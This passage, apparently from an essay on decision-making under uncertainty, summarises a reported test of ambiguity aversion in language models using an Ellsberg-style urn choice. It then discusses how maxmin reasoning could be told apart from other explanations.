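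Most of the models in these tests are small or no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better. The tests also let models abstain but not ask someone, and asking is often the best choice for the patch agent.

### Language models and the unknown urn

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a test of ambiguity aversion in language models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Each model chose between betting on red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and making the same bet on an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Steering towards "sadness" made two of them, Qwen3-4B and a thinking version of Olmo3-7B, less averse to the unknown urn.

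These choices are consistent with maxmin, but also with other explanations. A model that gave red a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn would also choose the known one. Ruling this out requires a matching bet on black, as in Ellsberg's own questions. A model that gave red a probability of exactly one half would be indifferent, and might always break ties in favour of the known urn. Slightly raising the prize on the unknown urn would test for that, since an indifferent model would switch and a maxmin model with a wide credal set would not.
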